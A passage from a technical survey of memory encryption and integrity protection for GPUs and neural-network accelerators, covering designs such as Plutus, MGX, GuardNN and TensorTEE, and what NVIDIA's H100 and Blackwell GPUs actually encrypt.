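Yuan, Awad and colleagues rejected 4-byte MACs in the 2022 paper, which has the same lead author. They correctly argued that two of the 2²⁵ blocks in a 4 GB memory are likely to have the same MAC if MACs are shorter than about 50 bits. But a match does not by itself give the attacker a forgery. The MAC also covers the block's address and counter, so moving one of the two blocks to the other's address would produce a different MAC. The stronger reason for longer MACs is that an attacker who can reboot the machine at will gets many attempts at a forgery.

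### Read-only and streaming data

A replay attack needs an older version of the data. Data that a program never changes has no older version, so a MAC is enough to protect it. GPU programs have a lot of such data, including constants, textures, their own code and much of their input. The 2022 design therefore leaves this data out of the tree and encrypts all of it with one shared counter, which stays on the chip.

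Each partition tracks read-only data with a table of 1,024 bits that covers memory in 16 KB regions. The GPU sets a region's bit when the CPU copies data in and clears it at the first write. Suppose the shared counter is 3 and a kernel writes to the third block of a read-only region. The GPU gives the region a major counter of 3, sets the third block's minor counter to 1 and leaves the other minor counters at 0. The other blocks remain readable because the GPU originally encrypted them with the shared counter, 3, followed by zeros.

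Input that is read-only during one kernel may change before the next, when the CPU loads new data into the same memory. An attacker could then replace the new data with the previous kernel's input. To prevent this, the program can issue a new command that marks the region read-only again and updates the shared counter from the region's own counters.

The design also reduces MAC traffic. If a program reads a 4 KB chunk from start to finish, a single 8-byte MAC can cover the chunk, which adds 0.2% to the traffic. If it reads just a few lines, the GPU would have to fetch the rest to check that MAC. The hardware therefore stores MACs for both chunks and lines, and predicts which to use. Eight trackers in each partition record whether the program touches all 32 lines of recently used chunks. The predictions were right 83% of the time. After a wrong prediction, the GPU may have to fetch the whole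 chunk again, but altered data still fails the check.

However, the GPU passes data to its cores before verifying it, and it can't verify a chunk until all the lines have arrived or the tracker times out after 6,000 cycles. At the simulated clock speed, 6,000 cycles is about 4 microseconds, during which a program can compute with altered data. Rogers and colleagues had objected to the running hashes of Suh and colleagues on similar grounds, although the delay there could be much longer.

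Yuan, Awad and colleagues simulated a GPU based on NVIDIA's Turing, with 336 GB/s of GDDR bandwidth, running 15 programs that use memory heavily. The average performance loss fell from 53.9% with a direct copy of the CPU design to 8.1%, and metadata traffic fell from 189% of the data traffic to 6%. In fdtd2d, which simulates electromagnetic waves, nearly all accesses were both read-only and streaming, and metadata added less than 1% to the traffic. Programs that write a lot or access scattered memory addresses, such as bfs (graph search) and lbm (fluid simulation), still slowed down noticeably.

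When the two previous designs ran on the same simulated GPU, PSSM lost 18.6%, close to its original result, but Common Counters lost 49.4%. Na and colleagues had reported a smaller loss for Common Counters, but they simulated one counter cache for the whole GPU, which avoids duplicate copies, and many of their programs seldom used memory. Adding common counters to PSSM saved 1.2 percentage points, but adding them to the 2022 design saved only 0.4, presumably because most segments with uniform counters are read-only anyway.

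### Checking data by its values

Chunk MACs help little with scattered accesses. *Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, 2023) skips many MAC fetches by checking the decrypted data itself. GPU data often repeats a few values, such as zero, and under AES-XTS, changing any bit of the ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block on decryption. If a decrypted block consists of values that the GPU has seen recently, an attacker has almost certainly not altered it, so the GPU doesn't need to fetch the MAC.

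Each partition keeps a cache of 256 recent 32-bit values and compares the upper 28 bits of each. A scrambled value matches one of them with probability 256/2²⁸, or 2⁻²⁰. A 16-byte piece contains four values, and Plutus requires at least three to match:

chance of a false pass ≈ 4 × (2⁻²⁰)³ = 2⁻⁵⁸

This is a quarter of the chance of guessing a 56-bit MAC, the size SGX uses. Requiring only two matches would raise the chance to about 2⁻³⁷. Both pieces of a 32-byte sector have to pass, or the GPU fetches the MAC as usual. Plutus also includes the block's counter in the AES-XTS mask, so an old ciphertext decrypts to random values. This relies on the counters being correct, so Plutus still needs a tree to protect them.

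Writes are harder because the GPU can leave a MAC out of date only if the new data is certain to pass the value check when it is next read. Plutus therefore reserves a quarter of the cache for common values that it never evicts, and skips the MAC update only when the data matches those values. Skipping MACs also leaks information, because someone watching the memory bus can tell from the missing fetches that a sector contained common values. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge this leak but exclude it from their threat model.

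Plutus also adds a second set of counters, which are only 3 bits each and have their own small tree. Most GPU data changes rarely, so these counters are usually enough, and the GPU reads the full counters only when a small one has reached its limit.

Plutus's biggest gain came from a simpler change, hashing smaller blocks. In PSSM, each hash in the tree covers a 128-byte line, so checking one counter requires fetching all four of the line's sectors. Plutus hashes 32-byte blocks, so it needs to fetch only one sector. The smaller blocks make the tree about nine times as large, but programs ran 10.6% faster on average. On their own, the value check made programs 4.9% faster and the small counters 2.1%.

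With all three changes, programs on a simulated Volta ran 16.9% faster than with PSSM, and metadata traffic fell by 48%, though the paper's conclusion gives lower figures of 11.65% and 42%. The baseline was PSSM with an 8-byte MAC for every sector, the slowest of its four variants. In the PSSM paper, programs lost 42% of their speed with that variant, so a design 16.9% faster would still lose about 32%. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different programs, but it suggests that one MAC per line may save more than Plutus's three changes together on programs that read consecutive data.

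### Comparing the slowdowns

The table lists average losses compared with an unprotected GPU. Only the three Turing rows are directly comparable. The other rows differ in the programs used and the design each team started from, and the MAC lengths give different levels of security.

| Design | Simulated GPU | Programs | MACs | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Counters | TITAN X Pascal | 28, mixed | arrive with the data | 20.7% | 2.9% |
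| Common Counters | TITAN X Pascal | 28, mixed | fetched separately | – | 13.9% |
| PSSM | Volta, 868 GB/s | 16, mixed | 8 bytes per line | 59.2%, with 2-byte MACs per sector | 19.1% |
| PSSM | Volta, 868 GB/s | 16, mixed | 4 bytes per line | 59.2%, with 2-byte MACs per sector | 16.8% |
| Common Counters, repeated | Turing, 336 GB/s | 15, memory-heavy | 8 bytes per line | 53.9% | 49.4% |
| PSSM, repeated | Turing, 336 GB/s | 15, memory-heavy | 8 bytes per line | 53.9% | 18.6% |
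| 2022 design | Turing, 336 GB/s | 15, memory-heavy | 8 bytes per line or 4 KB chunk | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Plutus | Volta, 868 GB/s | medium to heavy memory use | 8 bytes per sector, often skipped | that of PSSM with 8-byte MACs per sector | 16.9% faster than PSSM |

Another design stores one base counter for each chunk of memory and a small difference from it for each block, so the counters take up almost no space. Like VAULT, it also compresses the data to make room for the MACs. It is part of the work that had reduced the average performance loss to about 2% in simulation by 2023. On this evidence, a GPU could have full replay protection with a performance loss of 2% to 10% on typical programs, and more on programs with scattered writes.

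The four designs in the table were all simulated in GPGPU-Sim, a program that models a GPU cycle by cycle, and any estimates of the area they add also came from software. Na and colleagues put the caches for common counters at 0.11 mm², or 0.02% of the TITAN X die, without the AES engines. Geng, Che and colleagues went a step closer to hardware with *Secure Scattered Memory*, a recent CPU design that replaces encryption, MACs and the tree by splitting data into several shares that are meaningless on their own. They synthesised the circuit for a commercial 28 nm process and reported an area of 0.27 mm² and a power draw of 285 milliwatts. Synthesis produces a detailed circuit design but does not test a finished chip.

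### Memory outside the GPU package

Salus (2024) is designed for GPUs that extend their memory over CXL, a standard link for attaching memory to processors. *CXL-GPU* (Gouk, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also covers this kind of extension. Memory on a CXL link is outside the GPU's package, so even someone who trusts HBM has a reason to encrypt the CXL memory.

Data in such a system moves between the distant memory and the GPU's own memory. Encryption and MACs usually depend on the address, so for each move the GPU must decrypt the data, encrypt it again for the new address, compute new MACs and update the trees on both sides. Rogers and colleagues had avoided the same work for pages that move to disk by using fixed page numbers instead of addresses.

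Securing transfers between processors also adds significant overhead in systems where several GPUs share memory at a fine grain. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied these systems in *Supporting Secure Multi-GPU Computing with Dynamic and Batched Metadata Management*.

### Should a GPU trust its HBM?

The teams that worked on GPU memory protection disagreed about whether HBM needs it. The 2022 paper treats HBM inside the package as out of an attacker's reach and protects only GDDR. Yuan, Solihin and Zhou objected that Rowhammer can change the contents of stacked memory without anyone opening the package. Abdullah and colleagues argued for protecting HBM on commercial grounds. GPU makers buy memory stacks from other companies, and if the GPU protects its own data, they can choose the cheapest or fastest stack without trusting its maker. None of the three papers tested an attack on HBM.

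Yang and Jog, in *LÆGIS* (2026), assume that HBM is secure because it is inside the package, so they leave it in plaintext, as NVIDIA does. They add that nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a server GPU's HBM, although one exists for a GPU with GDDR6.

They address the encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU. When a program needs more memory than the GPU has, the driver keeps part of the data in CPU memory and moves pages over when the GPU requests them. In confidential-computing mode, the CPU first has to encrypt each page in software, at only 1.3 GB/s. Each encryption also needs a number that never repeats, called an initialization vector, which does the same job as a counter. The CPU and GPU both derive this number from the order of the transfers, so the CPU can't encrypt a page until the page's place in that order is known.

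LÆGIS stores a separate counter for each page in HBM, so the CPU can encrypt pages in advance, while the driver would otherwise be waiting for requests. Stored counters normally need an integrity tree, but trusted HBM makes the tree unnecessary. LÆGIS can treat many gigabytes of HBM as being as safe as the 4 KB of on-die memory that SGX used for the counters at the top of its tree. In simulations based on measurements of a real GPU, programs ran 2.2 times as fast on average as under current confidential computing, or 2.7 times as fast when the driver prefetched pages more aggressively.

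## Neural-network accelerators that compute version numbers, from 2020

The GPU designs shrink the counters and the tree, but they still store both in memory, because a GPU program may write any block any number of times. An accelerator built only for neural networks is more predictable, because a compiler sets the order of its memory reads and writes before the network runs. The chip can therefore calculate a block's version number when it needs it instead of fetching it from memory. With no version numbers stored in memory, the chip needs no integrity tree to protect them, and the MACs are the only security metadata left there.

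Hua and colleagues at Cornell proposed this in 2020 under the name MgX, and Hua and colleagues published the final version, MGX, in 2022.

### Version numbers from the schedule

A typical neural-network accelerator has a large array of multipliers, some megabytes of on-chip memory and a small control processor. It has no ordinary data cache. Software copies data onto the chip and results back out, usually in chunks much larger than a cache line. In MGX, the program on the control processor also supplies a 64-bit version number with every read and write.

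Each write to an address needs a version number that the chip has never used there under the current key, and each read needs the number from the latest write to that address. Different addresses can share a number, because the address also goes into AES. Reads can therefore come in any order, and so can writes, provided that each address gets only one write per number.

MGX assigns version numbers differently to each of a neural network's three main kinds of data. All the weights share one number. It stays constant while the network processes queries and goes up by one at each training step, which updates every weight once. Activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, use a count that rises whenever the accelerator writes out a layer's results. Gradients, which training computes from the last layer back to the first to determine how to change the weights, have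 a similar but separate count. A two-bit tag distinguishes the three kinds, so a weight and an activation that occupy the same address at different times can't share a keystream.

Every session starts with new keys. An accelerator that puts 1,000 inputs a second through a 1,000-layer network could then run for 280,000 years before it ran out of version numbers. The version numbers for a 127-layer network take up 1 KB of on-chip memory. They don't have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to change them.

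### Two layers, step by step

Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies an input X by weights W to get Y, and the second multiplies Y by weights V to get Z. The matrices do not fit on the chip, so the software cuts X, Y and Z into two tiles each, and W and V into four. The first tile of Y is X₁W₁ + X₂W₃ and the second is X₁W₂ + X₂W₄. The accelerator uses X₁ for both tiles of Y before it loads X₂, so it has to write out two partial sums and read them back later.

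The table shows version numbers in brackets. X starts at version 10. Every step also reads one tile of weights, which is always at version 1. The first four steps follow an example by Hua and colleagues.

| Step | Computation | Activations read | Activations written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₁W₁ | X₁ (10) | partial Y₁ (11) |
| 2 | X₁W₂ | none, X₁ is on the chip | partial Y₂ (11) |
| 3 | X₂W₃ + partial Y₁ | X₂ (10), partial Y₁ (11) | Y₁ (12) |
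| 4 | X₂W₄ + partial Y₂ | partial Y₂ (11) | Y₂ (12) |
| 5 | Y₁V₁ | Y₁ (12) | partial Z₁ (13) |
| 6 | Y₁V₂ | none, Y₁ is on the chip | partial Z₂ (13) |
| 7 | Y₂V₃ + partial Z₁ | Y₂ (12), partial Z₁ (13) | Z₁ (14) |
| 8 | Y₂V₄ + partial Z₂ | partial Z₂ (13) | Z₂ (14) |

Before step 5, an attacker could put back the partial Y₁ from step 1 along with its MAC. The accelerator computed that MAC with version number 11 but now checks it with 12, so the check fails. The software can store Z where X used to be. The last version number used at those addresses was 10, so 13 and 14 don't repeat a keystream.

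Convolutions work the same way. If layer k writes its output tₖ times, and the input to the first layer has number n, the final output of layer i has the number

n + t₁ + t₂ + … + tᵢ

During training, the accelerator has to keep every layer's activations until it computes the gradients. It can read them back at any time because it can recalculate their version numbers from this formula.

### Larger MAC blocks

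MGX uses one 8-byte MAC for every 512 bytes, which adds 1.6% to the data instead of 12.5%. An open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx reads 512 bytes at a time, so the larger block doesn't make it fetch unneeded data. For the 288 GiB in the earlier SGX calculation, the MACs would take 4.5 GiB instead of 36 GiB, and MGX wouldn't need to store the 41 GiB of version numbers and tree nodes.

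Hua and colleagues simulated two accelerators, a large one based on Google's first TPU and a small one for phones and similar devices. They ran several image-recognition networks, the language model BERT and a recommendation model. SGX-style protection with a 32 KB metadata cache increased memory traffic by 36% for inference and 40% for training. MGX, which has no metadata cache, increased it by 2.4% for inference and about 3% for training. SGX-style protection increased running time by 24% on the large accelerator and 32% on the small one, while MGX increased it by 3.2% for inference and 4.7% for training.

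They also tested the two changes separately. With computed version numbers but small MAC blocks, inference took 8% longer and training 12% longer than without protection. With large MAC blocks but stored version numbers, inference took 16% longer and training 20% longer. Both changes are needed, though removing the stored version numbers and the tree helps more.

The large accelerator had four channels of DDR4, or about 77 GB/s, and NVIDIA's Rubin has 250 times that bandwidth. The percentage of extra traffic should carry over to faster memory, since it depends on block sizes and access patterns. The simulation can't show whether encryption engines would keep up with faster memory. It also left out weight updates during training.

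### Who supplies the numbers?

MGX relies on software to calculate version numbers correctly. If a bug makes the software use the same number twice at one address, a keystream repeats. Hua and colleagues answer that software inside a TEE is trusted anyway, because it could output the secret directly. That is a fair answer for malicious software, but a bug of this kind would be easy to miss because the program would still compute the right results. Hardware that increments a counter at every write prevents this bug.

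The same group moved part of the version-number generation back into hardware in *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020). The accelerator keeps the counters for writes, and the untrusted host CPU supplies the numbers for reads. A wrong number on a read makes the data decrypt to garbage, but it can't cause a keystream to repeat. The accelerator also has no instruction that outputs data in plaintext, so a malicious host can choose which operations to run but can't extract the input or the weights.

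A user who wants only secrecy can turn off the MACs, and the accelerator then fetches no metadata. Each write still produces fresh ciphertext, which AES-XTS does not provide. A user who also wants integrity gets a signed hash of all the instructions the accelerator ran, including the version numbers the host supplied for reads.

Hua and colleagues built the encryption-only version on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, so it has run on real hardware, unlike the GPU designs. On four image-recognition networks it lost 0.2% to 3.1% of its speed. Most of the loss came from having only three AES engines, and a fourth reduced the largest loss to 1.9%. In simulation, encryption with MACs slowed inference by about 5% and training by about 7%, against 25% and 29% for SGX-style protection. (The text of the paper prints the first two figures as 1.05% and 1.07%, but its comparison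 table suggests that they are multiples of the unprotected running time.)

*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a design for accelerators that share a chip and its memory with a CPU, as in phones and cars. A program in a CPU enclave drives the accelerator and keeps one version number for each tensor (an array of weights or activations) or part of one. A small region of memory, protected by an ordinary tree, holds these numbers. The rest of memory uses encryption without counters, so the version numbers are used only in the MACs. TNPU therefore detects replay, but an eavesdropper can still see when a value at an address repeats.

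With TNPU, a small accelerator configuration ran 10.0% faster on average than with an integrity tree over all of memory, and a large one ran 7.5% faster. When three accelerators shared the metadata caches, the gains rose to 13.3% and 8.7%. These gains are relative to another protected design, so they don't show how much slower TNPU is than an unprotected accelerator. Unlike MGX, TNPU keeps a separate MAC for each small block.

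*SoftVN* (2022) applies the idea to general-purpose processors. A program that works on a few large arrays tracks one version number for each and supplies it when reading, so the processor needn't fetch stored numbers. In simulations of neural networks, graph processing and bioinformatics, this removed 82% of the overhead of SGX-style protection and made programs 33% faster on average. These averages imply that programs still took roughly 8% longer than without protection.

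### Training on a CPU and an accelerator together

When a large language model doesn't fit in an accelerator's memory, training is commonly split so that the accelerator computes the gradients and sends them to the CPU, which updates the weights and sends them back. Han, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *TensorTEE* that protecting the two chips separately slows training. With an SGX-style CPU and an MGX-style accelerator, communication grew from 12% to 53% of the running time when training a version of GPT-2. The two chips encrypt data in incompatible ways, so each transfer has to be decrypted, encrypted again for transit and converted once more on arrival. The CPU's weight updates also ran up to 3.7 times slower under SGX.

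TensorTEE considers SoftVN for the CPU side but objects that it assumes a simple, fixed flow of data. Software for training language models splits and merges tensors as it runs, so it is hard for a programmer to specify the right version number at every write. TensorTEE instead uses hardware that recognises tensors from the CPU's access pattern and keeps one version number for each on the chip. The models examined in the paper had only a few hundred tensors, many of them megabytes in size.

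Han and colleagues replaced the per-block MACs on the accelerator with one MAC per tensor. Checking that MAC requires the whole tensor, so a chip that waited for the check before computing would stall. TensorTEE lets the computation go ahead, tracks which results depend on unverified data, and finishes the checks before anything leaves the accelerator. It still checks program code immediately. Altered data can briefly affect calculations, but the results can't reach the CPU.

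Both sides now use the same version number for each tensor, so they can exchange ciphertext directly. In simulation, training ran 4.0 times as fast as with the earlier combination and 2.1% slower than with no protection.

### Choosing the schedule and the MAC blocks together

MGX works best when a layer reads its input in the same chunks in which the previous layer wrote it, but convolutional layers often read across those chunks. Suppose one layer writes its output in tiles of eight rows, and the next slides a 3 × 3 filter over that output. To compute eight rows, the second layer needs ten, including one from the tile above and one from the tile below. If each MAC covers a whole tile, the accelerator must fetch three tiles, or 24 rows, to use ten. With one MAC per row, it fetches only the ten rows but needs eight times as many MACs.

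*Seculator* (2022), a competing accelerator design, rejects 512-byte blocks because each layer of a modern image network may read its data in a different order. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that tries all possible sizes and orientations of MAC blocks for the data passing between layers. The tool also accounts for the encryption engine's speed and energy use when choosing tiles. If encryption is slower than memory, each byte that crosses the chip's edge takes longer, so a schedule that moves less data may beat the one that was fastest without encryption. Lee and colleagues note that the best choice for one layer can create extra traffic in the next, so the tool searches over several layers jointly.

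SecureLoop found schedules up to 33.2% faster than those from conventional tools, and up to 50.2% better in energy multiplied by running time. Both comparisons are between protected accelerators, so part of the slowdown that designers attribute to encryption can come from a schedule chosen without considering encryption.

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) also picks a MAC block size for each layer by analysing the whole network in advance, and combines the MACs of blocks into MACs for tiles and layers. To save hardware, it derives several keystreams from one AES engine with a few extra exclusive-or gates. If any two of these keystreams always differed by the same value, an attacker who knew some of the data could work out that value and use it to compare other blocks.

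### Irregular programs and GPU caches

Unpredictable reads don't affect the version numbers, but they make large MAC blocks wasteful. The recommendation model in the MGX tests looks up short entries scattered across huge tables, so Hua and colleagues kept one MAC per 64 bytes for those tables. They did the same for an accelerator that matches DNA fragments against a reference genome. Computing the version numbers reduced that accelerator's extra traffic from 34% to 12.5%, and MACs accounted for all that remained.

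Version numbers are harder to compute when writes are unpredictable, as in graph search. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by using an accelerator that expresses graph search as a series of matrix multiplications, each of which writes every result the same number of times. The overhead on two graph algorithms fell from 32.7% to 5.0%. A general GPU program doesn't have to take this form, and the hardware can't enforce it.

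A further difficulty on GPUs is that a version number based on the program's schedule can repeat, even when the program is regular. Results pass through the level-2 cache, which controls when they are written to memory and may write a line out, load it again and write it out a second time within one kernel. The GPU would need to prevent such double writes or fall back on ordinary counters, as in Common Counters.

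### Does language-model inference fit?

This approach suits the weights very well because they don't change while the model answers queries. One version number covers all of them, even on a GPU with ordinary caches. The 2022 GPU design already encrypts read-only data with a single on-chip counter. With one MAC per 512 bytes, a model that reads 14 GB of weights for each token would also read about 220 MB of MACs.

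In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network sends each token to a few of many groups of weights, called experts. The compiler can't predict which experts a token will need, but reading an expert doesn't change its version number. The experts' outputs vary in size from one input to the next. Hua and colleagues emulated a similar case, in which a network skips some of its results depending on the input, and found that one shared version number still works as long as later layers read only what the accelerator wrote.

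Routing tokens to experts weakens secrecy. GuardNN relies on an accelerator's addresses and timing being independent of the data, but a router makes the addresses depend on the data. Someone watching the bus could see which experts each token used, even with everything encrypted.

The key-value cache needs more work. To avoid repeating calculations, a language model stores numbers in this cache for every token it has processed, and it reads all of them for each new token. BERT, the language model in the MGX tests, processes a text in one pass and has no such cache. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. Seven conversations at that model's maximum length of 4,096 tokens would take up slightly more memory than its 14 GB of weights, so on a busy server, inference no longer consists mostly of reading weights.

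But the accelerator only appends to the cache. It writes each entry once and reads it many times, so all the entries in a conversation can share one version number. When the conversation ends and its memory goes to another customer, the new entries need a new number. Serving software usually allocates cache memory in pages, so the chip could keep a number for each page. For 200 GB of cache, 8-byte numbers would take less than 1 MB with 2 MB pages and about 24 MB with 64 KB pages.

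MACs cause a subtler problem. Each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) in that Llama model adds 256 bytes of keys per token, which is half of the 512-byte block that one MAC covers. If a head's keys lie next to each other in memory, the accelerator writes a MAC when the block is half full and another when it is full, both with the same version number. An attacker could put back the half-full block with its old MAC, and the block would pass the check. The accelerator could avoid this by holding the block on the chip until it is full, or it could use one MAC per 256 bytes, which would raise the extra traffic from 1.6% to 3.1%.

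The remaining question is which software to trust. The program that assigns cache pages usually runs on the host CPU and constantly changes the assignments as requests arrive and finish. Under MGX it would have to run inside a CPU TEE, because reassigning a page without a new version number would expose two customers' data. GuardNN's hardware counters would prevent that exposure, but they would give each token's entries a different number, and the host would have to supply thousands of these numbers every time the model read a long conversation.

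## What shipping GPUs encrypt, from H100 in 2023 to Rubin and MI455X in 2026

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU on sale with a confidential-computing mode, which NVIDIA released for early access in July 2023. In this mode the H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the CPU but keeps it in plaintext in HBM, where access controls shut out other devices and the host's software. It uses none of the memory encryption that researchers had been simulating. NVIDIA has since encrypted the links between its GPUs, and AMD offers the same. NVIDIA also says that one of its GPUs, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts its memory, which is GDDR rather than HBM.

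### From film protection to the H100

The access controls around the H100's memory derive from copy protection for films. To play protected video, NVIDIA's GPUs set aside a region of memory for the decoded frames. If a hardware unit reads from this region and then tries to write outside it, the GPU raises a fault. Only the display hardware, which sends the frames to the screen, may move them out of the region.

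When confidential computing arrived on CPUs, NVIDIA engineers asked whether a similar region of memory could hold a customer's data. They first tried this with new firmware on Ampere, the generation before the H100. Only a small security processor called SEC2 could both read from the region and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote there. This kept data secret but not code, and did not protect either from being altered. Microsoft offered it as a preview to some Azure customers.

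The engineers wanted full protection for the H100, but they asked for the necessary hardware late in the chip's development. Adding an encryption engine to every HBM channel at that stage would probably have been a larger change than tightening access controls. NVIDIA doesn't give this as a reason for leaving HBM unencrypted, and the late request can't explain the same choice in later generations, whose designers had years of notice.

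### One prompt on an H100

Suppose a customer sends a prompt to a language model whose weights are already in the H100's memory. The prompt arrives in a virtual machine protected by a CPU TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. When the virtual machine started, its driver and the GPU agreed on a secret and used it to derive separate keys for each direction and type of traffic.

The driver encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a MAC. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a part of CPU memory that both the host and the GPU can access. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the MAC, decrypts the prompt and writes it to HBM in plaintext. The cores then read the prompt and the weights as they would on an unprotected GPU. The copy engine encrypts the answer before it leaves the GPU.

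*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this prevents replay on the link. The driver and the GPU each count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails its check. As on Intel's links between processors, this works because there is a trusted chip at both ends.

Access control protects data in HBM instead. The H100 puts most of its memory in a "compute protected region". One firewall blocks the CPU from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers. A second blocks other GPUs connected over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. Hardware units inside the GPU can't write outside the region unless they encrypt what they write.

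Because the data is in plaintext, the GPU has to erase it before anyone else can use the memory. To trace how the H100 does this, Gu, Valdez and colleagues modified NVIDIA's drivers to record what the drivers sent (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). In confidential mode, SEC2 overwrites freed memory with zeros and checks a MAC on each command to do so. A GPU with encrypted memory could make old data unreadable just by discarding the key.

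Gu and colleagues also found that certain pointers to SEC2's commands cross PCIe with neither encryption nor a MAC, so a malicious host could redirect SEC2 to forged commands. The attack fails because the commands themselves carry MACs, but the host can still read the commands. They reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed fields.

### Why NVIDIA left HBM in plaintext

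NVIDIA's stated reason for leaving HBM unencrypted is that it considers on-package memory secure against common physical attack tools such as bus probes. Volos and colleagues built Graviton on the same premise in 2018. Neither group reported testing the premise or estimated what an attack would cost.

The claim covers only common tools. NVIDIA's white paper divides physical attacks into basic ones, which confidential computing should stop, and sophisticated ones, which it leaves out of scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur give probes on PCIe and DDR memory, both of which run across a circuit board, as examples of basic attacks. Gu and colleagues classify opening the package to probe HBM as sophisticated. They note that modern packages have many layers and dense wiring, so an attacker would probably destroy the chip.

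In a list of things that confidential mode doesn't slow down, NVIDIA explains why it doesn't encrypt HBM. The list includes memory bandwidth because HBM isn't encrypted. So NVIDIA considered plaintext acceptable because an attack would be difficult, and leaving HBM unencrypted kept memory at full speed.

When NVIDIA later let several H100s work together in one protected virtual machine, it encrypted their PCIe traffic but left NVLink in plaintext. It did so even though NVLink runs outside the GPU packages, through separate switch chips, where an attacker could reach it without opening a package. Gu and colleagues attribute the decision to performance, citing an NVIDIA presentation.

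Two research teams go further and treat plaintext HBM as necessary. Gu and colleagues write that a GPU can process code and data only if they are in plaintext in its memory. That is true of the H100, which has no encryption engine between its memory and its cores. It wouldn't be true of a GPU with inline memory encryption, which would decrypt data on its way from memory to the cores.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CloakLM* that encrypting HBM would impose a "prohibitive overhead" on every memory access. They give no measurement, and simulations by Yuan and colleagues suggest otherwise. In those simulations, encryption alone reduced performance by less than 6% on average, and the large losses came from fetching security metadata.

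### Does Blackwell encrypt its HBM?

Published accounts of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, contradict each other. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100, one of the Blackwell GPUs with HBM, introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. They expected the encryption to slow the B100 noticeably, since memory encryption had added significant overhead on the CPUs they tested. But they cited no source for the HBM claim, and they didn't test a B100 because no cloud company offered one in confidential mode at the time.

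Jain and colleagues wrote the opposite in June 2026. They wrote that confidential computing on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell controls who can read HBM but leaves the contents in plaintext. They didn't test this either, and they have a stake in the answer because encrypted HBM would make their software, CloakLM, much less useful. CloakLM shuffles a model's weights and scatters them across HBM so that someone who obtains a raw copy of the memory can't easily reassemble the model.

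NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues. The August 2025 version of the white paper, revised to cover Blackwell, describes encrypted PCIe traffic and adds encrypted NVLink as a Blackwell feature. It doesn't describe HBM encryption. It mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that passage covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, and the H100's HBM is in plaintext, so the phrase can't be taken literally.

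The strongest evidence is in release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published the same month. They describe the confidential modes of the B200, another Blackwell GPU with HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 in almost the same words, but only the RTX entry adds that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory. If the B200 also encrypted its HBM, NVIDIA would have had good reason to say so in the B200 entry.

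Measurements fit this reading but can't prove it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared a server with eight B200s with confidential mode on and off. They list the encrypted paths as PCIe, NVLink and the channel that carries commands to the GPU. HBM isn't on the list, although their introduction loosely describes data as encrypted in GPU memory. They were measuring performance and assumed the security worked.

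On a single B200 with well-configured software, a language model ran between 0.2% faster and 0.6% slower in confidential mode as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 32. This rules out a shortage of AES engines like the one in the SEAL simulations. The GPU could still have an engine for every memory channel, since that would add only a short delay that other threads could hide. Engines that were always on would also slow confidential and normal mode equally, so they would not show up in the comparison.

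The amount of free memory is better evidence about integrity protection. Confidential mode took a fixed 700 MB of the B200's 183 GB, for data that the driver moves into protected memory. Even a sparse scheme such as MGX's, with an 8-byte MAC for every 512 bytes, would take about 2.9 GB. So confidential mode evidently doesn't store a MAC for each block in ordinary HBM. It could still keep MACs in the error-correction storage, or encrypt without metadata.

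The B200's HBM is almost certainly in plaintext, and the claim about the B100 is probably a mistake. Chrapek and colleagues were right about NVLink, but they may have wrongly assumed that the new protection also covered memory. NVIDIA stated outright that the H100's HBM is unencrypted, but it does not do so for Blackwell in any of these documents. Measuring HBM latency with confidential mode on and off would help, because even a fast AES engine delays every read. The test would miss only an engine that is always on.

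### The GPU that does encrypt its memory

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose GDDR7 is on the circuit board, gained confidential computing in August 2025 with version 580 of NVIDIA's data-centre driver. As on the H100, a virtual machine exchanges encrypted data with the GPU through a bounce buffer. But NVIDIA says that in this mode the GPU also encrypts "transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM".

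This shows that a GPU maker can build and sell inline memory encryption. To keep up with the card's memory, the engines must complete about 100 billion AES operations per second, roughly as many as AMD's fastest server CPU needs.

The release notes leave out most of what a security engineer would want to know:

- the cipher, its mode and the length of the key
- whether the GPU detects altered data or prevents replay
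- how much encryption slows the GPU or reduces its usable memory
- whether encryption stays on outside confidential mode

The protection may cover only secrecy. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe data in bounce buffers as "encrypted and signed", but mention only encryption for the RTX PRO 6000. AES-XTS or something similar would fit that description and add no memory traffic, but it would share the weaknesses of AMD's and Intel's CPU schemes against an attacker on the wires. This is a guess from one sentence, and the GPU could use counters or MACs that NVIDIA didn't mention.

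An owner could narrow down the possibilities without NVIDIA's help by measuring memory capacity and bandwidth in confidential mode. If the GPU stored an 8-byte MAC for every 128-byte line in ordinary memory, usable capacity would fall by about 6 GB. If it fetched those MACs separately from the data, programs that read memory continuously would lose bandwidth. If neither capacity nor bandwidth fell, the GPU would either have no MACs or store them where they arrive with the data.

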